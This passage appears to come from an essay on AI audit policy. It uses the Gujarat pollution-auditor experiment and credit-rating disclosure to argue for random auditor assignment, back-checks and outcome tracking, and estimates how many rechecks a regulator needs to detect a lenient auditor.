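The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
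3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, typically ten days later, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, and that 73% were only just within it. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit.

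The back-checks showed that the true readings didn't cluster just below the limit, so factories weren't aiming there to save money. An outsider who saw only the auditors' reports might have thought they were.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-checked readings under the old system were within the limit, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. The difference of 29 percentage points consisted of false "compliant" readings, which implies that auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings that should have failed. Nobody could have calculated that share from the pass rate alone. Under the new system, false "compliant" readings fell by 23 points, or about 80%.

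Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the central fund paid them, so better auditors didn't cause the change. A single published pass rate for each firm would have averaged its honest and dishonest work, which is a strong argument for separating verdicts by who chose and paid the auditor.

The factories also responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones released less into the water. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

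The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since every factory in the new system got them all. Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks alone would be weak, because a factory could still look for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, though the researchers didn't assign that change at random.

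Increasing government inspections was less effective. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report on the same project, presents preliminary results in which doubling inspections from two to four a year led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The report suggests that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. A table of verdicts would probably have little effect for the same reason if no insurer, buyer or regulator acted on it.

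Gujarat's regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require the auditors' work to be double-checked.

None of this involved publishing auditors' records, so it supports back-checks and independent assignment more than disclosure. Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI, because the colleges could use the same instruments at the same chimney, while two red teams may reasonably try different attacks.

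Several proposals would bring parts of the Gujarat system to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign the audits. But joining would be voluntary, and developers looking for a lenient auditor would presumably stay out. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund started by their own industry body. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake judges the risk. Such an insurer would read auditors' records unusually closely.

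### Grades and what happened afterwards

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The SEC requires registered US agencies to report, for each grade, how many ratings stayed the same, moved to another grade, ended in default or were withdrawn over one, three and ten years. Investors can use these figures to check whether borrowers with better grades defaulted less often. Including withdrawn ratings is the same precaution as counting abandoned audits.

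It is hard to say how much these statistics have improved ratings. The big agencies had published default studies for years before 2008 and still gave top grades to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. Those securities were fairly new, so past defaults gave little warning. AI auditors will face this problem with nearly every new model.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened disclosure duties for credit rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate afterwards. Agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, apparently to protect their reputations. The Act also exposed agencies to more lawsuits and penalties, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of publishing statistics. But it suggests that AI auditors under pressure might fail more systems, including good ones.

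Borrowers usually pay for their own credit ratings, and Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects the ratings. Strobl and Xia found that ratings from an agency paid by borrowers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A gap between an AI auditor's severity grades before and after the client's comments might be a similar warning sign.

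### Outcomes for AI audits

AI has no single event as clear as a default, but three kinds of evidence could play that part.

Harmful incidents matter most to the public, but they are rare and slow to appear. A chatbot with ten million users may cause more incidents than a worse one with ten thousand, so the registry would need to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. It would also have to decide whether the audit should have caught the fault behind each incident.

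Vulnerabilities that others find later are more common. The registry could publish the share of passed systems in which someone found a serious flaw within a year, and compare it with the share for systems that passed only after repairs. However, popular products attract more researchers, and an update after the audit may have introduced the flaw. Staufer and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what would make their results obsolete, such as substantial retraining. Only flaws that were within an audit's scope and present in the version tested should count against that audit.

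Repeat tests give the quickest answer, and a regulator can choose the cases at random. The developer would have to keep a copy of the audited version. One team could regrade the original test records, which is cheap and would reveal whether the auditor had graded too generously. Another could attack the system from scratch, which costs more but would show whether the auditor had searched hard enough for problems.

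A fresh test can miss a real flaw because AI systems don't give the same answer every time. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1.5% of attempts, as Pellworth's did. A second team that makes 100 attempts has a 22% chance of never seeing one. With 400 attempts, the chance is about 0.2%.

The number of audits is a tougher constraint. In the earlier example, 4.5% of the systems the strict auditor passed were unsafe, compared with 20.8% for the lenient auditor. Even if the second team were always right, a regulator would have to recheck about 64 passes from each auditor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%, each auditor would first need to issue 320 passes. Corriden issued 26 in two years, so a regulator would have to recheck nearly all of its passes for about five years.
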